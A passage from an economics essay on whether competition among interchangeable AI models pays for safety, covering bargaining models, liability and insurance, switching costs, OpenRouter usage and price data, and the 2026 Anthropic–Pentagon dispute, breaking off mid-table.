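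With enough customers, however, a provider may find it worthwhile to invest so much that its customers add nothing. Its decision alone then determines how safe the model is, and its bargaining power matters more. If ρ is 0.5 and β is 1, halving φ cuts the provider's data by 37 percent and the effective amount by 21 percent. Tsoy also finds that providers invest more under subscriptions than when they charge by the amount of text, which raises the firms' running costs and discourages them from using the model.

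### When customers have other models to choose from

The main model has a single provider, so an agency's only alternative is to do without AI. Tsoy's appendix covers the case where the agency can turn to another provider instead.

Suppose the model saves each of the 20 agencies $50 compared with its best alternative, before the agency pays $12 in accident costs and $7 for its own safety data. That leaves a gain of $31, and the provider receives half, or $15.50. The provider therefore receives $310 from the 20 agencies together, or $286 after paying for its own data.

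If a rival then offers a similar model, the agency has a better alternative, and the provider's model may be worth only $30 more than that alternative. The provider's fee above running costs falls to $5.50. It still collects 25 units of data, because another unit would save the agencies as much as before and the provider would still receive half of that saving. If its model is worth only $21 more than the alternative, the fee above running costs falls to $1 per agency. The total of $20 does not cover the roughly $24 the provider spends on data, so it leaves the market.

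Commoditization at first resembles this improvement in the customer's alternative, which lowers fees but leaves investment in safety unchanged. If customers instead became tougher negotiators, the provider's bargaining power would fall and it would invest less in safety, even if no rival appeared. But as models become nearly perfect substitutes, commoditization begins to resemble the last case, in which profits are too low for the provider to stay. Tsoy counts only running costs and safety data, so a provider that also had to pay for training would reach that point sooner.

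Tsoy's result for several providers also requires some obstacle to switching. Without one, providers would compete until none earned anything from its customers, and all but one would exit. This is a problem for the second view, because in Hörner's argument customers keep sellers careful only if they can leave freely. The two arguments work together only if switching is easy enough for disappointed customers to leave, but a provider can still charge the rest more than its running costs.

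The threat of a newcomer has a similar effect. If a newcomer could match the established provider's investment, the provider would profit only by spreading its safety costs over enough customers. With subscriptions and φ = 0.5, it would need more than two customers.

Open-weight models give firms another alternative. Tsoy says that these also leave investment unchanged, but then gives a level of safety that is generally lower than before. The two statements are compatible if the first is about firms that use the open-weight model only as a bargaining threat and the second is about firms that adopt it. In the example, agencies that adopted it would still reach their target of 12, but each would have to collect 11 units itself, at a total cost of $220. If the hosted provider's data alone had brought them to 15, they would fall back to 12, since none of them would pay for more.

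### Standards, fines and subsidies

A minimum safety standard for the agencies changes nothing if it is below their target. If the law required 15 units in the example, each agency would spend $3 more on data and save $2.40 in accident costs, a net loss of $0.60. Safety would rise, and the provider would collect as much as before. In Tsoy's model, such a standard never reduces the provider's investment, but a very strict one could lead firms not to use AI at all.

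A standard for the provider can raise the industry's profits. If the law required the provider to collect 100 units, the agencies would collect fewer and still reach 12. When the model is worth $50 to each agency, the agencies would gain $50 in total and the provider would lose $25. The agencies could afford to pay the provider to collect 100 units voluntarily, but each one negotiates separately, and only after the provider has invested. Again, a strict enough standard could drive the provider out.

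Fines for accidents increase *b*, which raises the target. If β is 1, doubling *b* raises the target by 41 percent but lowers profits. Subsidies raise profits but cost public money, and who should receive them depends on whether the agencies are still adding their own data. While they are, a subsidy to the agencies raises their target, but a subsidy to the provider only lets the agencies collect less data. Once the agencies have stopped adding data, only a subsidy to the provider increases safety. Moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider would not help in either case, because the provider would recover the money through higher fees.

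In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reached a less encouraging result about standards, finding that weak ones can backfire. In their model, a provider and one downstream firm agree on how to share revenue before either invests. The provider then raises the product's safety, and the firm can raise it further. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each pays the square of the increase it makes.

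If they share revenue equally and face no regulation, the provider raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the firm raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875. If the law requires the firm, but not the provider, to reach 0.49, the provider can leave all the safety work to the firm. The firm then spends 0.2401 of its 0.245 in revenue and barely makes a profit, while the provider's profit rises to 0.245. The product's safety falls slightly, from 0.5 without the law to 0.49 with it.

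Standards for both the provider and the firm can produce much better results. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the firm must reach 1, safety doubles and each earns 0.25. A private promise to do the same would be unreliable, because once the provider had reached 0.5, the firm would earn more by stopping at 0.75. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

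Weak standards backfire in one model and not the other partly because of when the parties agree on payment. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after investing, so investing less raises its customers' costs and lowers its fee. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the provider's share is already fixed, and the law guarantees that the firm will make up for what the provider leaves undone. A developer that sets its prices after releasing an AI model is closer to Tsoy's case. One that signs a long revenue-sharing contract before the AI model exists has more to gain from leaving safety to its customers.

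## The view that markets pay only for the safety buyers receive

People who hold the third view think competition between interchangeable models can make them safer for buyers without paying developers to protect third parties. If they are right, whether the market rewards a safeguard depends on who benefits from it.

If a stranger uses North's model to attack a hospital, the travel agency's bookings are unaffected. Hörner's argument that sellers stay careful because customers can leave doesn't apply here, because the attack harms none of North's customers.

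Some evidence suggests that people would pay for their own protection. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and had them choose between hypothetical subscription plans with different prices and privacy terms. Zou estimated from their choices that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. The figure rose from $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, as one would expect if people pay according to what they stand to lose. However, users spent no real money in the survey, and only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. None of the plans offered protection to anyone except the user, so the results don't show what people would pay to protect others.

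### A safeguard worth having that nobody sells

Suppose a safeguard adds 3 cents to the cost of each dollar of use. It saves the customer 1 cent and, averaged over all customers, prevents 10 cents of harm to other people. Society spends 3 cents and gains 11, so the safeguard is worth having. But a customer who considers only its own costs will pay no more than 1 cent for it.

If North and South both sell at marginal cost, a dollar of use costs each a dollar to supply. The safeguard raises North's cost to $1.03, but customers will pay North at most $1.01 while South charges $1.00. North would lose 2 cents on every dollar of use, with no profit to cover the loss.

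Now suppose North's customers have some reason to stay, so it can charge $1.00 for use that costs it 80 cents. It could add the safeguard, raise its price to $1.01 and keep 18 cents instead of 20. North can easily afford this, but it would lose a tenth of its profit, and no customer would leave if it did nothing. The decision therefore depends on what the people who run the company want. They could still afford the safeguard unless competition cut the margin below 2 cents. Wider margins would address the complaint that developers cannot afford third-party safety, but they would not make it profitable.

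The result changes if the customer receives more of the benefit. Suppose the customer gains 4 cents and other people gain 7, so the total is still 11. Customers who can see the difference will now prefer a safe model at $1.03 to a plain one at $1.00. Sellers that leave out the safeguard will lose these customers, so competition at marginal cost, which previously ruled out the safeguard, now forces sellers to include it.

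### Liability, insurance and common rules

Courts can also change the result. The customer pays 1 cent toward the safeguard, so North needs another 2 cents to break even. Adding the safeguard therefore becomes profitable once developers expect to be liable for more than a fifth of the 10 cents of harm. South faces the same liability, so it cannot undercut North by ignoring it. Making customers liable would also work if they can check for the safeguard. A customer who expected to owe more than 2 cents would pay that much extra to avoid the liability.

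This stops working when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose North sells $10 billion of use a year, and the 10 cents of harm per dollar comes from a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. If North is worth only $15 billion, its expected loss is at most 1 percent of that, or $150 million a year, which is 1.5 cents per dollar of use. Adding the customer's 1 cent gives 2.5 cents, which is less than the safeguard costs, even if the law holds North responsible for all the harm. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes for this reason. Commoditization makes the problem worse, because a company with thin margins is worth less and has less to lose in court.

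One remedy is to make developers carry insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers would then insist on minimum precautions against catastrophe. If North lacked the safeguard, an insurer responsible for the full $100 billion would have to charge it about 10 cents per dollar of use, and would want to check that the safeguard was in place. The proposal depends heavily on liability law, because an insurer has little reason to care about harm that nobody can claim for. Some disasters may also be too large for any insurer to cover.

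Under a common rule, like crash standards for cars, no one has to sue, and neither seller can undercut the other by leaving out the safeguard. Customers pay 3 cents for a benefit of 1 cent, and other people gain 10 cents. But the regulator has to estimate the costs and benefits roughly correctly. If the safeguard prevented only 1 cent of harm to others, the rule would require 3 cents of spending for a total benefit of 2 cents, whereas developers who were liable for the full harm would correctly leave the safeguard out. The rule also gives customers a reason to look for a seller it doesn't cover, since a model without the safeguard at $1.00 is still a better deal for them.

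### The customer on the point of leaving

Sellers can also undervalue safety that benefits their own customers. In 1975, the economist Michael Spence studied a monopoly that chooses both its price and its quality, and attributed the problem to information that prices don't convey.

Suppose North has no rivals and charges everyone the same price. Half of its sales go to large agencies, which would pay an extra 8 cents per dollar of use for better protection against leaks. The other half go to small agencies, which would pay only 1 cent more and are close to giving up on AI. The protection costs North 3 cents per dollar of use. The average customer values it at 4.5 cents, so customers as a group would gain from it. But North can raise its price by only 1 cent before the small agencies leave, so it would earn 2 cents less per dollar of use. If it raised the price by the full 8 cents, it would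 keep the large agencies but lose the small ones. With a current margin of 20 cents per dollar, its profit on every $100 of current sales would then fall from $20 to $12.50.

Ellison (2022), in *Monopoly*, a set of lecture slides, derives the general rule. Let *v*(*s*; θ) be what a customer of type θ will pay for a product of quality *s*, where types run evenly from 0 to 1 and higher types will pay more. Supplying one unit costs *c*(*s*). To sell to a share *q* of customers, the seller must set a price that the least eager of them will accept, which is *v*(*s*; 1 − *q*). Its profit is

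*q*[*v*(*s*; 1 − *q*) − *c*(*s*)].

For any given *q*, the seller therefore improves quality until one more step costs as much as it is worth to that least eager customer:

∂*v*/∂*s* (*s*; 1 − *q*) = *c*′(*s*).

The best quality for customers as a group satisfies the same equation, but with the left side replaced by the average of ∂*v*/∂*s* over everyone who buys. The seller can learn from sales about the customer who is about to leave, but not about those who would have stayed anyway. A regulator who wanted to correct the quality would need that average, which Spence considered difficult to find out. The seller can also provide too much quality, if customers who are close to leaving care about it more than the others do. There is no error if all customers are alike.

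When switching is easy, customers who are about to leave an AI developer are usually considering a rival rather than giving up AI. In *Imperfect Platform Competition*, White and Weyl (2010) found a version of Spence's problem in markets such as operating systems, where one group of users cares how many people join from another group. They argue that competition may ease the problem, because people who might switch are often more typical of users in general than people who might quit altogether. If AI customers can switch with almost no difficulty, nearly all of them are close to leaving, so a developer that tries to keep them will come close to serving the average customer, which favors buyer-facing safety.

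White and Weyl expect a different result when sellers differ in the quality at issue. To apply this to AI, suppose North is known for privacy and South for low prices. The customers North is most likely to lose to South are those who care least about privacy, so North has a reason to offer less privacy than its loyal customers want.

Neither case helps the hospital's patients, who have no account with North to close. Ellison's formulas leave out harm to them, so even when all customers are alike and the seller chooses the best quality, that quality is best only for the customers.

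### Market failure in AI

Bengio and colleagues list market failure as one of four broad obstacles to managing AI risks. Their example is fake sexual images made without the subject's consent, which harm the victim but not the maker of the AI system. Companies have even less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. Harm from AI is particularly hard to trace because responsibility may lie with the developer, the firm that built a product on the model, the business that deployed it or the person who used it. In the example with the 3-cent safeguard, if victims can recover only a tenth of their losses, the developer expects to pay 1 cent, so the safeguard still loses money. Governments may hesitate to correct this with rules if they think other countries will not do the same.

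Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examined when ordinary incentives are enough to make a company's products safe. Market forces work well if customers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, and if the company expects to deal with them for a long time. Liability and regulation are meant to work where market forces don't. Askell and colleagues thought all three were weaker for AI than for most products. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, and its developer may be sincerely overconfident about it. Regulators who cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lax, and companies can avoid them by moving to another country. Some of the people affected have no bargaining power because they aren't the customers. For example, courts, not defendants, buy the software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and that software may be biased.

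Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by getting to market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, industry standards, liability and customers together make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. On this account, a price war mostly benefits the public, but competition over speed can hurt it when outsiders bear part of the cost.

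Askell and colleagues assume that being first is worth a good deal, which fits a commodity market poorly. They grant that companies have less reason to rush if being first is worth less, so commoditization may relieve the pressure to release models early. But it does not remove the 10 cents of harm, which falls on other people however long the developer takes.

Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, an assumption they call a worst case and do not believe. Employees and investors often care how a product affects the world. Those motives could determine what the version of North with a 20-cent margin does, but they cannot keep a company in business at a loss.

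### When outsiders benefit anyway

The two kinds of safety are harder to separate in practice than in the example, because the same training may provide both. Tsoy lists refusing to give unqualified advice and refusing to assist with misconduct among the behaviors that developers can improve with the same methods. Suppose such training costs 3 cents and better advice alone is worth 4 cents to the customer. North will do the training to win sales, and everyone else will get the protection against misconduct without paying for it.

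The market could pay for a lot of third-party safety, but only up to the point where customers stop benefiting. Suppose another half a cent spent on testing for weapons misuse would prevent 2 cents of harm to outsiders and do nothing for customers. That testing would be a better bargain for society than many things customers buy, but no customer will pay for it. Some customers, such as the firm that tests its clients' networks, would even pay for the better advice without the refusals.

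Buyers may also fear being tied to a disaster. Askell and colleagues point out that a failure large enough to hit much of the population would also hit the developer's own customers, so the harm would not fall only on outsiders, although companies may still give it too little weight. The prospect of sharing in that harm gives a customer little reason to pay for safety, because one agency's choice of provider hardly changes the risk. But an agency can avoid embarrassment by using another developer. Suppose the travel agency, which spends $24,000 a year on North's model, would lose $50,000 in bad publicity and hurried repairs if that model played a part in a disaster. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of this by one in 1,000 is worth $50 to the agency, or about 0.2 cents per dollar of use. To make up the missing 2 cents, it would have to lower the chance by nearly one in 100. Easy switching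 weakens this motive further, because an agency that can replace North in an afternoon has less to lose from North's disgrace.

Finally, some customers pay for ethical reasons, and some switched providers for those reasons in 2026. Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, tested this motive in a laboratory market where six sellers and five buyers traded for 24 rounds. Each product was worth 50 to its buyer. One version cost nothing to make but took 60 from a third person, while the other cost 10 and harmed nobody. Buyers gained nothing extra from the harmless version, yet it made up about 45 percent of sales. Its price was higher by less than the extra 10 it cost to make, so buyers and sellers shared the expense. Adding more sellers lowered prices and, if anything, slightly raised the harmless version's share. Bartling and Weber suggest that lower prices made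 buyers more willing to spend some of their savings on others, which would be a point in favor of commoditization.

The participants knew that the harm was certain, would fall on a particular person, and would be six times the cost of preventing it. An AI customer weighs a tiny chance of harm to strangers, and a purchasing manager does so with an employer's money. But suppose 45 percent of AI customers, measured by use, paid the full 3 cents. If the harm comes from accidents that are equally likely with any customer, such as an AI agent damaging someone else's records, their choice prevents 4.5 of the 10 cents of harm. If it comes from deliberate attacks, their choice prevents almost nothing, because customers who pay extra to protect strangers were not planning to attack them, and the attackers can buy from South.

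## How interchangeable AI models are in practice

Each of the three views assumes that rival models are close substitutes and that customers can easily switch between them. The best public evidence on this comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software can reach hundreds of models through one connection and programmers can change models by editing one line of code. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and sellers charge by the token.

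OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for switching, so they probably switch more readily than most buyers. Its data are therefore stronger evidence when they show loyalty than when they show switching, because customers who stay with one model even on OpenRouter are likely to do so elsewhere. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use a developer's own app, such as ChatGPT. The marketplace is also small. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put its share at just under 1 percent of the market for running models, and Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, put it at about 2 percent of the world's tokens.

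### Falling prices

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined data from OpenRouter and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report the same fall in a later journal version. But the average price customers paid on OpenRouter barely changed during 2025, because customers moved to better models as those became affordable. In January, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on an index that combines several tests of ability. In December, it came from one scoring 0.44.

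*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) follows the marketplace until October 2026 and estimates that the price of a given level of capability and speed fell by 71 percent a year. This happened mainly because new models did the same work for less, while the price of any particular model hardly fell. Sellers changed their list prices in only 3.5 percent of weeks, and two heavily used models became more expensive after promotional launches: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash in August 2026.

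The market for hosting open-weight models comes closest to what Bertrand described, where two sellers keep undercutting each other on the same product. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and sell its output, and the number of hosting companies on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. At least ten companies offered each of 14 open-weight models. Weighted by use, prices for open-weight models changed in 10.5 percent of weeks, compared with 0.9 percent for closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

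Demirer and colleagues found that hosting companies charged very different prices even for the same open-weight model. Faster hosts tended to charge more, and some were over five times as fast as the slowest. Many of these companies did not develop the models they host, so a price war among them would not directly reduce a developer's budget for safety research.

### Paying more for the same test scores

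Open-weight models are much cheaper than closed ones with the same test scores. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and estimated the discount at 85 to 91 percent, depending on which other features they held equal.

Buyers often pass up this discount, though nearly all of them would take it if they cared only about price and test scores. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December as customers took up a cheap closed model for programming from Elon Musk's company xAI. Other counts are similar. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the share at about a third in late 2025. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) found 25 percent over the six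 months to February 2026.

Open-weight models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens because they are cheaper. If a closed model costs $1 per million tokens, an open-weight one costs 10 cents, and open-weight models handle 30 percent of tokens, then for every 100 million tokens customers spend $70 on closed models and $3 on open-weight ones, or about 4 percent of the total. An expensive model can likewise have a larger share of revenue than of tokens. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 47 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but earned 83 percent of its paid revenue, according to Zhang and colleagues. In the median week, the ten highest-earning models brought in 88 percent of revenue.

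Spending is the better guide to which developers can afford safety work. Token shares are more useful for estimating how much AI use developers can't see, although OpenRouter's figures exclude models that people run on their own machines.

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations of why so many customers pay the higher price. The tests may miss real differences in ability, or customers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, worries about privacy or poorer support. The second explanation would support the view that trust sells, and privacy is part of buyer-facing safety. But nobody has measured how much of the price gap is due to privacy, let alone to other safeguards.

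Closed models also differ in ways that tests don't measure. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and scored 60.4 percent on a programming test, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Customers still used Claude more, although the full version of Gemini had only just come out. Fradkin lists a better feel for programming work, the brand, and a closer fit with programming tools as possible reasons, but not safety.

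Models are closer to interchangeable for easy tasks. In late 2025, the models customers used scored an average of 0.51 for programming but only 0.32 for translation. About 90 percent of tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less, although the best model scored above 0.7. An open-weight model can therefore compete for most of this work even if it trails the best closed models.

### How fast leading models lose customers

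No model on OpenRouter keeps the largest share for long. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most used models in December had existed in February. Zhang and colleagues studied model versions that ranked in the top tenth for capability at launch. The median version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and, by their estimate, 96 percent over a full year. Income fell much less than share because total spending on OpenRouter rose about twelvefold over a typical version's first year. The median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than shortly after launch.

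They attribute about four fifths of the lost share to newer models from rivals. The developer's own newer models account for 10 to 14 percent, or about a third if customers tend to stay with one developer. Some developers keep their customers much better. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, with little effect on rivals.

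Klein and Leffler argue that sellers stay honest to protect future profits, so this loyalty matters. A developer has few future profits to protect from any one version, but many more if its customers move on to its next version. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a developer pulls ahead in capability, its lead shrinks by roughly 40 to 50 percent a year. Even at that fast rate, a good reputation could still be worth protecting long after any one model has lost its customers.

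The turnover also means that developers lose market share when they delay a release for testing. A leading version loses about 7 percent of its share each week, mostly to newer models from rivals. If a developer held back a finished model for four more weeks of testing, the rivals' gains alone would make the model's market share about a fifth smaller than if it had been released immediately. In the economic model that Zhang and colleagues use, each release has a fixed cost that includes safety work. When this cost rises, developers in the model release new versions less often and make each one a bigger improvement.

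Developers of closed models seem to feel competition more through a shortage of time than through falling prices. The pressure varies with the kind of work. Leading versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks but took about seven months to lose half their share of role-play, and their share of translation did not decline.

### How many models customers use

Fradkin found that four popular apps on OpenRouter, two for programming and two for chatting with fictional characters, each used several models. But an app has many users, and each user may stick to one model.

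Individual customers mix models less. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90 percent of their tokens to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly experimenting. Almost all the widely used models on Azure then came from OpenAI, so many firms using two models still relied on one developer.

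Borri and colleagues analyzed data on individual OpenRouter accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. About 60 percent of accounts used at least two models at some point, but the median account sent 93 percent of its tokens to one model. Some of this apparent loyalty comes from accounts that barely used the service, since the median account was active on only three days. Accounts used two or more models on 32 percent of the days they were active.

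Customers can also rely on one model at a time and replace it often. In a sample of 277 apps, Zhang and colleagues found that older models lost share within each app nearly as fast as across OpenRouter as a whole. A new leading model typically became one of an app's ten most used within a week of arriving.

These habits affect how much business a developer loses from false refusals. If the travel agency prefers to keep nearly all its work with one developer, instead of sending only the blocked requests to South, North could lose the whole account after enough false refusals.

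### How much customers respond to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 percent. In Bertrand's market it is infinite, because a seller that charges a cent more loses every customer. A seller that maximizes profit has a margin, as a share of its price, equal to one divided by the elasticity, so an elasticity of 20 would leave a margin of 5 percent. The estimates for AI are far lower than 20, but they come from different comparisons.

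| Study | Prices compared | Elasticity | Fall in use if the price is 10 percent higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | The same open-weight model at different hosts, day by day | 1.11 | 10 percent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, adjusted for capability | About 0.7 | 6 percent |
| Lisk | Groups of similar models from one developer, week by week | 0.78 | 7 percent |

Demirer and colleagues measured how customers choose between sellers of the same model, so their study is the closest test of Bertrand's theory. Some of the response to price may come from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a cheaper host automatically. Taken literally, an elasticity of 1.11 would let a host keep 90 cents of every dollar as margin, which is hard to believe when companies are selling identical models. The estimate covers day-to-day price changes, and customers may respond more if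 a price difference lasts.

Zhang and colleagues compared models with different prices rather than tracking what happened when a developer changed its price. If expensive models have advantages that tests miss, customers will seem less sensitive to price than they are. Lisk combined each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value groups because the prices of individual models hardly moved. A group's average price can therefore fall just because customers switch to a cheaper model within it. Lisk also had to assume OpenRouter's share of the market. Raising that share from half to two thirds raises the estimated elasticity from 0.78 to 1.10.

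An elasticity below 1 is puzzling, because a seller facing it could raise its price, lose few customers and earn more. Either the estimates miss much of customers' response to price, or developers are deliberately charging too little. Lisk suggests developers may be keeping prices low to win customers who will later find it hard to leave.

Lisk's more reliable finding is that when a closed group of models becomes 10 percent more expensive, use of another closed group rises by about 1.3 percent, but use of an open-weight group rises by less than 0.1 percent. The first effect is about 15 times the second, and this ratio hardly changes when OpenRouter's assumed market share rises from half to two thirds. A closed developer that raised its price to pay for a safeguard would therefore lose customers mostly to other closed developers. A rule that applied to all closed developers would remove most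 of that disadvantage, even if open-weight models escaped the rule.

Customers respond much more strongly to capability than to price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share by about 15. At that rate, a small seller would lose about a quarter of its share if a safeguard made its model worse by a tenth of a standard deviation, or about five weeks of progress at recent rates. Raising its price by 10 percent to pay for a safeguard would reduce its share by only about 6 percent. Even if customers respond to price a few times more strongly than estimated, a safeguard that makes a model less useful may be harder to sell than one that makes it somewhat more expensive.

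### Why prices could still fall to cost

Narayanan and Kapur give several reasons to expect prices to approach cost as the market matures. At least three developers already offer models that perform similarly, and customers can see this from hundreds of published tests. Developers learn each other's methods quickly, so their costs are similar. Developers can sell anywhere in the world, unlike the railroads, which often had local monopolies. Collusion is unlikely because cheaper, slightly weaker models would undercut it.

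The OpenRouter data only partly fit this account. Costs may be similar and switching easy, but customers still pay more for some models than their test scores seem to justify. But Narayanan and Kapur are describing a later period, when developers no longer gain much from ever larger training runs. If capability drives customers' choices now, and rivals' capabilities stop changing, price could matter much more than current estimates imply.

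Narayanan and Kapur contrast AI developers with Apple, which keeps high margins partly by advertising qualities that are hard to measure, such as ease of use, instead of processor speeds. A reputation for safety might work similarly. They also suggest that buyers of writing and advice, who often cannot judge the quality even afterward, will rely on reputation and be slow to switch.

### How developers could make leaving expensive

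Narayanan and Kapur compare the products that developers are building on their models to business software. For decades, sellers of business software have kept 75 percent or more of their revenue after paying the direct cost of providing the software.

An AI company can keep customers by storing the information its product collects about them. Suppose the travel agency's assistant stores past conversations, searches the agency's documents and follows procedures that staff have refined over a year. South's model may be just as good, but it would start without any of this. The agency's staff may also know how to get good results only from North's product, or may have forgotten how to do the work without it.

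Contracts can make leaving more expensive, because a customer that has paid in advance or promised to spend a certain amount over several years loses money by switching. Companies such as Microsoft and Google can also include AI in office software that a customer already uses, so that the AI appears to cost nothing extra.

AI agents could create the strongest ties between customers and providers. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. They describe it as perhaps the first major release designed to act like a worker instead of a tool. An agent that works with every team would pick up knowledge that nobody has written down. Unless the customer could transfer that knowledge to another product, replacing the agent might be harder than replacing any ordinary software.

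Developers may not succeed in making it hard for customers to switch. Much of the data they would need sits in other companies' systems, such as Salesforce's. Common technical standards could make agents easy to swap, and experienced purchasing departments may refuse to sign contracts unless they can take their data with them. OpenAI's store for customized chatbots, an early attempt to build a marketplace around its models, did not tie customers to the company.

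### What lock-in would do to safety

Customers who cannot easily leave would give a developer more money and time for safety. North could delay a release for a month of testing without losing a fifth of its market. It could also accept more false refusals, since an agency that spent a year setting up its assistant would not leave over a few blocked questions. This would help third-party safety most, if North chose to spend the money on it.

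Lock-in would also give North larger future profits. Those profits discourage cheating only if North would lose them afterward, and locked-in customers may stay anyway. Suppose leak protection saves the agency an average of $5,000 a year, and North quietly removes it. If the agency finds out and South offers the same protection at the same price, the agency will leave if switching is free. But if switching costs $20,000 and the agency looks three years ahead, it will stay, because its expected losses from staying are only $15,000. Hörner's argument that the threat of leaving keeps sellers careful fails for the same reason.

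The agency's best chance to insist on safety is therefore before it signs. A choice that will last for years justifies more investigation than one it can quickly reverse, and the agency might pay an outside expert to examine North's security. It would also have more to protect, because an AI agent that works with every department might leak the payroll as well as the bookings a booking chatbot can leak. Lock-in could make buyer-facing safety a stronger selling point for new customers but weaken North's reason to maintain it for existing ones, unless the contract lets the agency check it and leave without penalty.

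Selling complete products could also keep more AI use under the developer's supervision, because North can monitor an agent that runs on its own computers and block misuse. But this protection would not cover use by customers who choose something cheaper. Narayanan and Kapur cite AI researcher Nathan Lambert's forecast that customers who do the most advanced work will pay high prices for the leading developers' products, while everyone else will use open models. In that market, the developers best able to pay for third-party safety would supervise only some AI use.

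Narayanan and Kapur want governments to consider rules soon that would help customers move their data and combine products from different companies, before lock-in becomes hard to undo. Such rules would make it easier for the agency to leave North after a leak. They would also reduce the margin North could use to pay for safeguards the agency does not value.

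## Whether customers have changed provider over safety

Nobody in 2026 measured how many customers a developer gained or lost by making its models safer while everything else stayed the same, but several disputes came close to such a test. Anthropic refused the US military's terms, and its app rose to the top of the charts. Anthropic and Google tightened their filters, and some users complained or took their work elsewhere. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data to help it catch misuse, which many of those customers did not want.

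### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that President Trump then ordered every federal agency to phase out the company's technology, and that OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a contract worth up to $200 million.

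Users reacted within a day. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 percent from Friday to Saturday, February 28. Over the four days to March 3, they averaged three times their level of the previous month. Claude's US downloads rose by 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On March 2, it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Some of the new users paid, since Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28 percent on Friday and another 25 percent on Saturday.

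The dispute very probably caused this jump. Uninstalls rose on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, grew by only 9 percent.

But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If one in 60 ChatGPT users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have doubled, while ChatGPT's would have shrunk by less than 2 percent. Lee's figures are consistent with a shift of roughly that size. ChatGPT had 13 percent fewer daily US users on Saturday than on Friday, but only 2 percent fewer than in the previous week. Visits to its website fell by 17 percent, but Lee compared a Sunday with the Monday before, so part of that fall may be a normal weekend drop.

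It is less clear what the users who left were objecting to. The dispute concerned contract terms, so neither chatbot became more or less safe for the people using it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* described the two companies' red lines as similar. It also noted that some people said they were leaving because OpenAI's president had donated $25 million to a group supporting Trump.

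The boycott is therefore evidence about reputation and ethics more than about technical safeguards. Most people whom autonomous weapons might harm are not Claude's customers, although American users had a personal stake in surveillance. Many who left ChatGPT also gave up less for their principles than Bartling and Weber's buyers, because both apps have free versions and Claude had just added a tool for importing information another assistant had stored about a user.

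### Whether the new users stayed

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be better aligned than critics had assumed. The surge supports that view only if the new customers came because of the mission and stay.

Claude kept growing. The table gives Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of daily US users among the seven leading chatbot apps, taken from its monthly briefs, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

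| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | about 4% |
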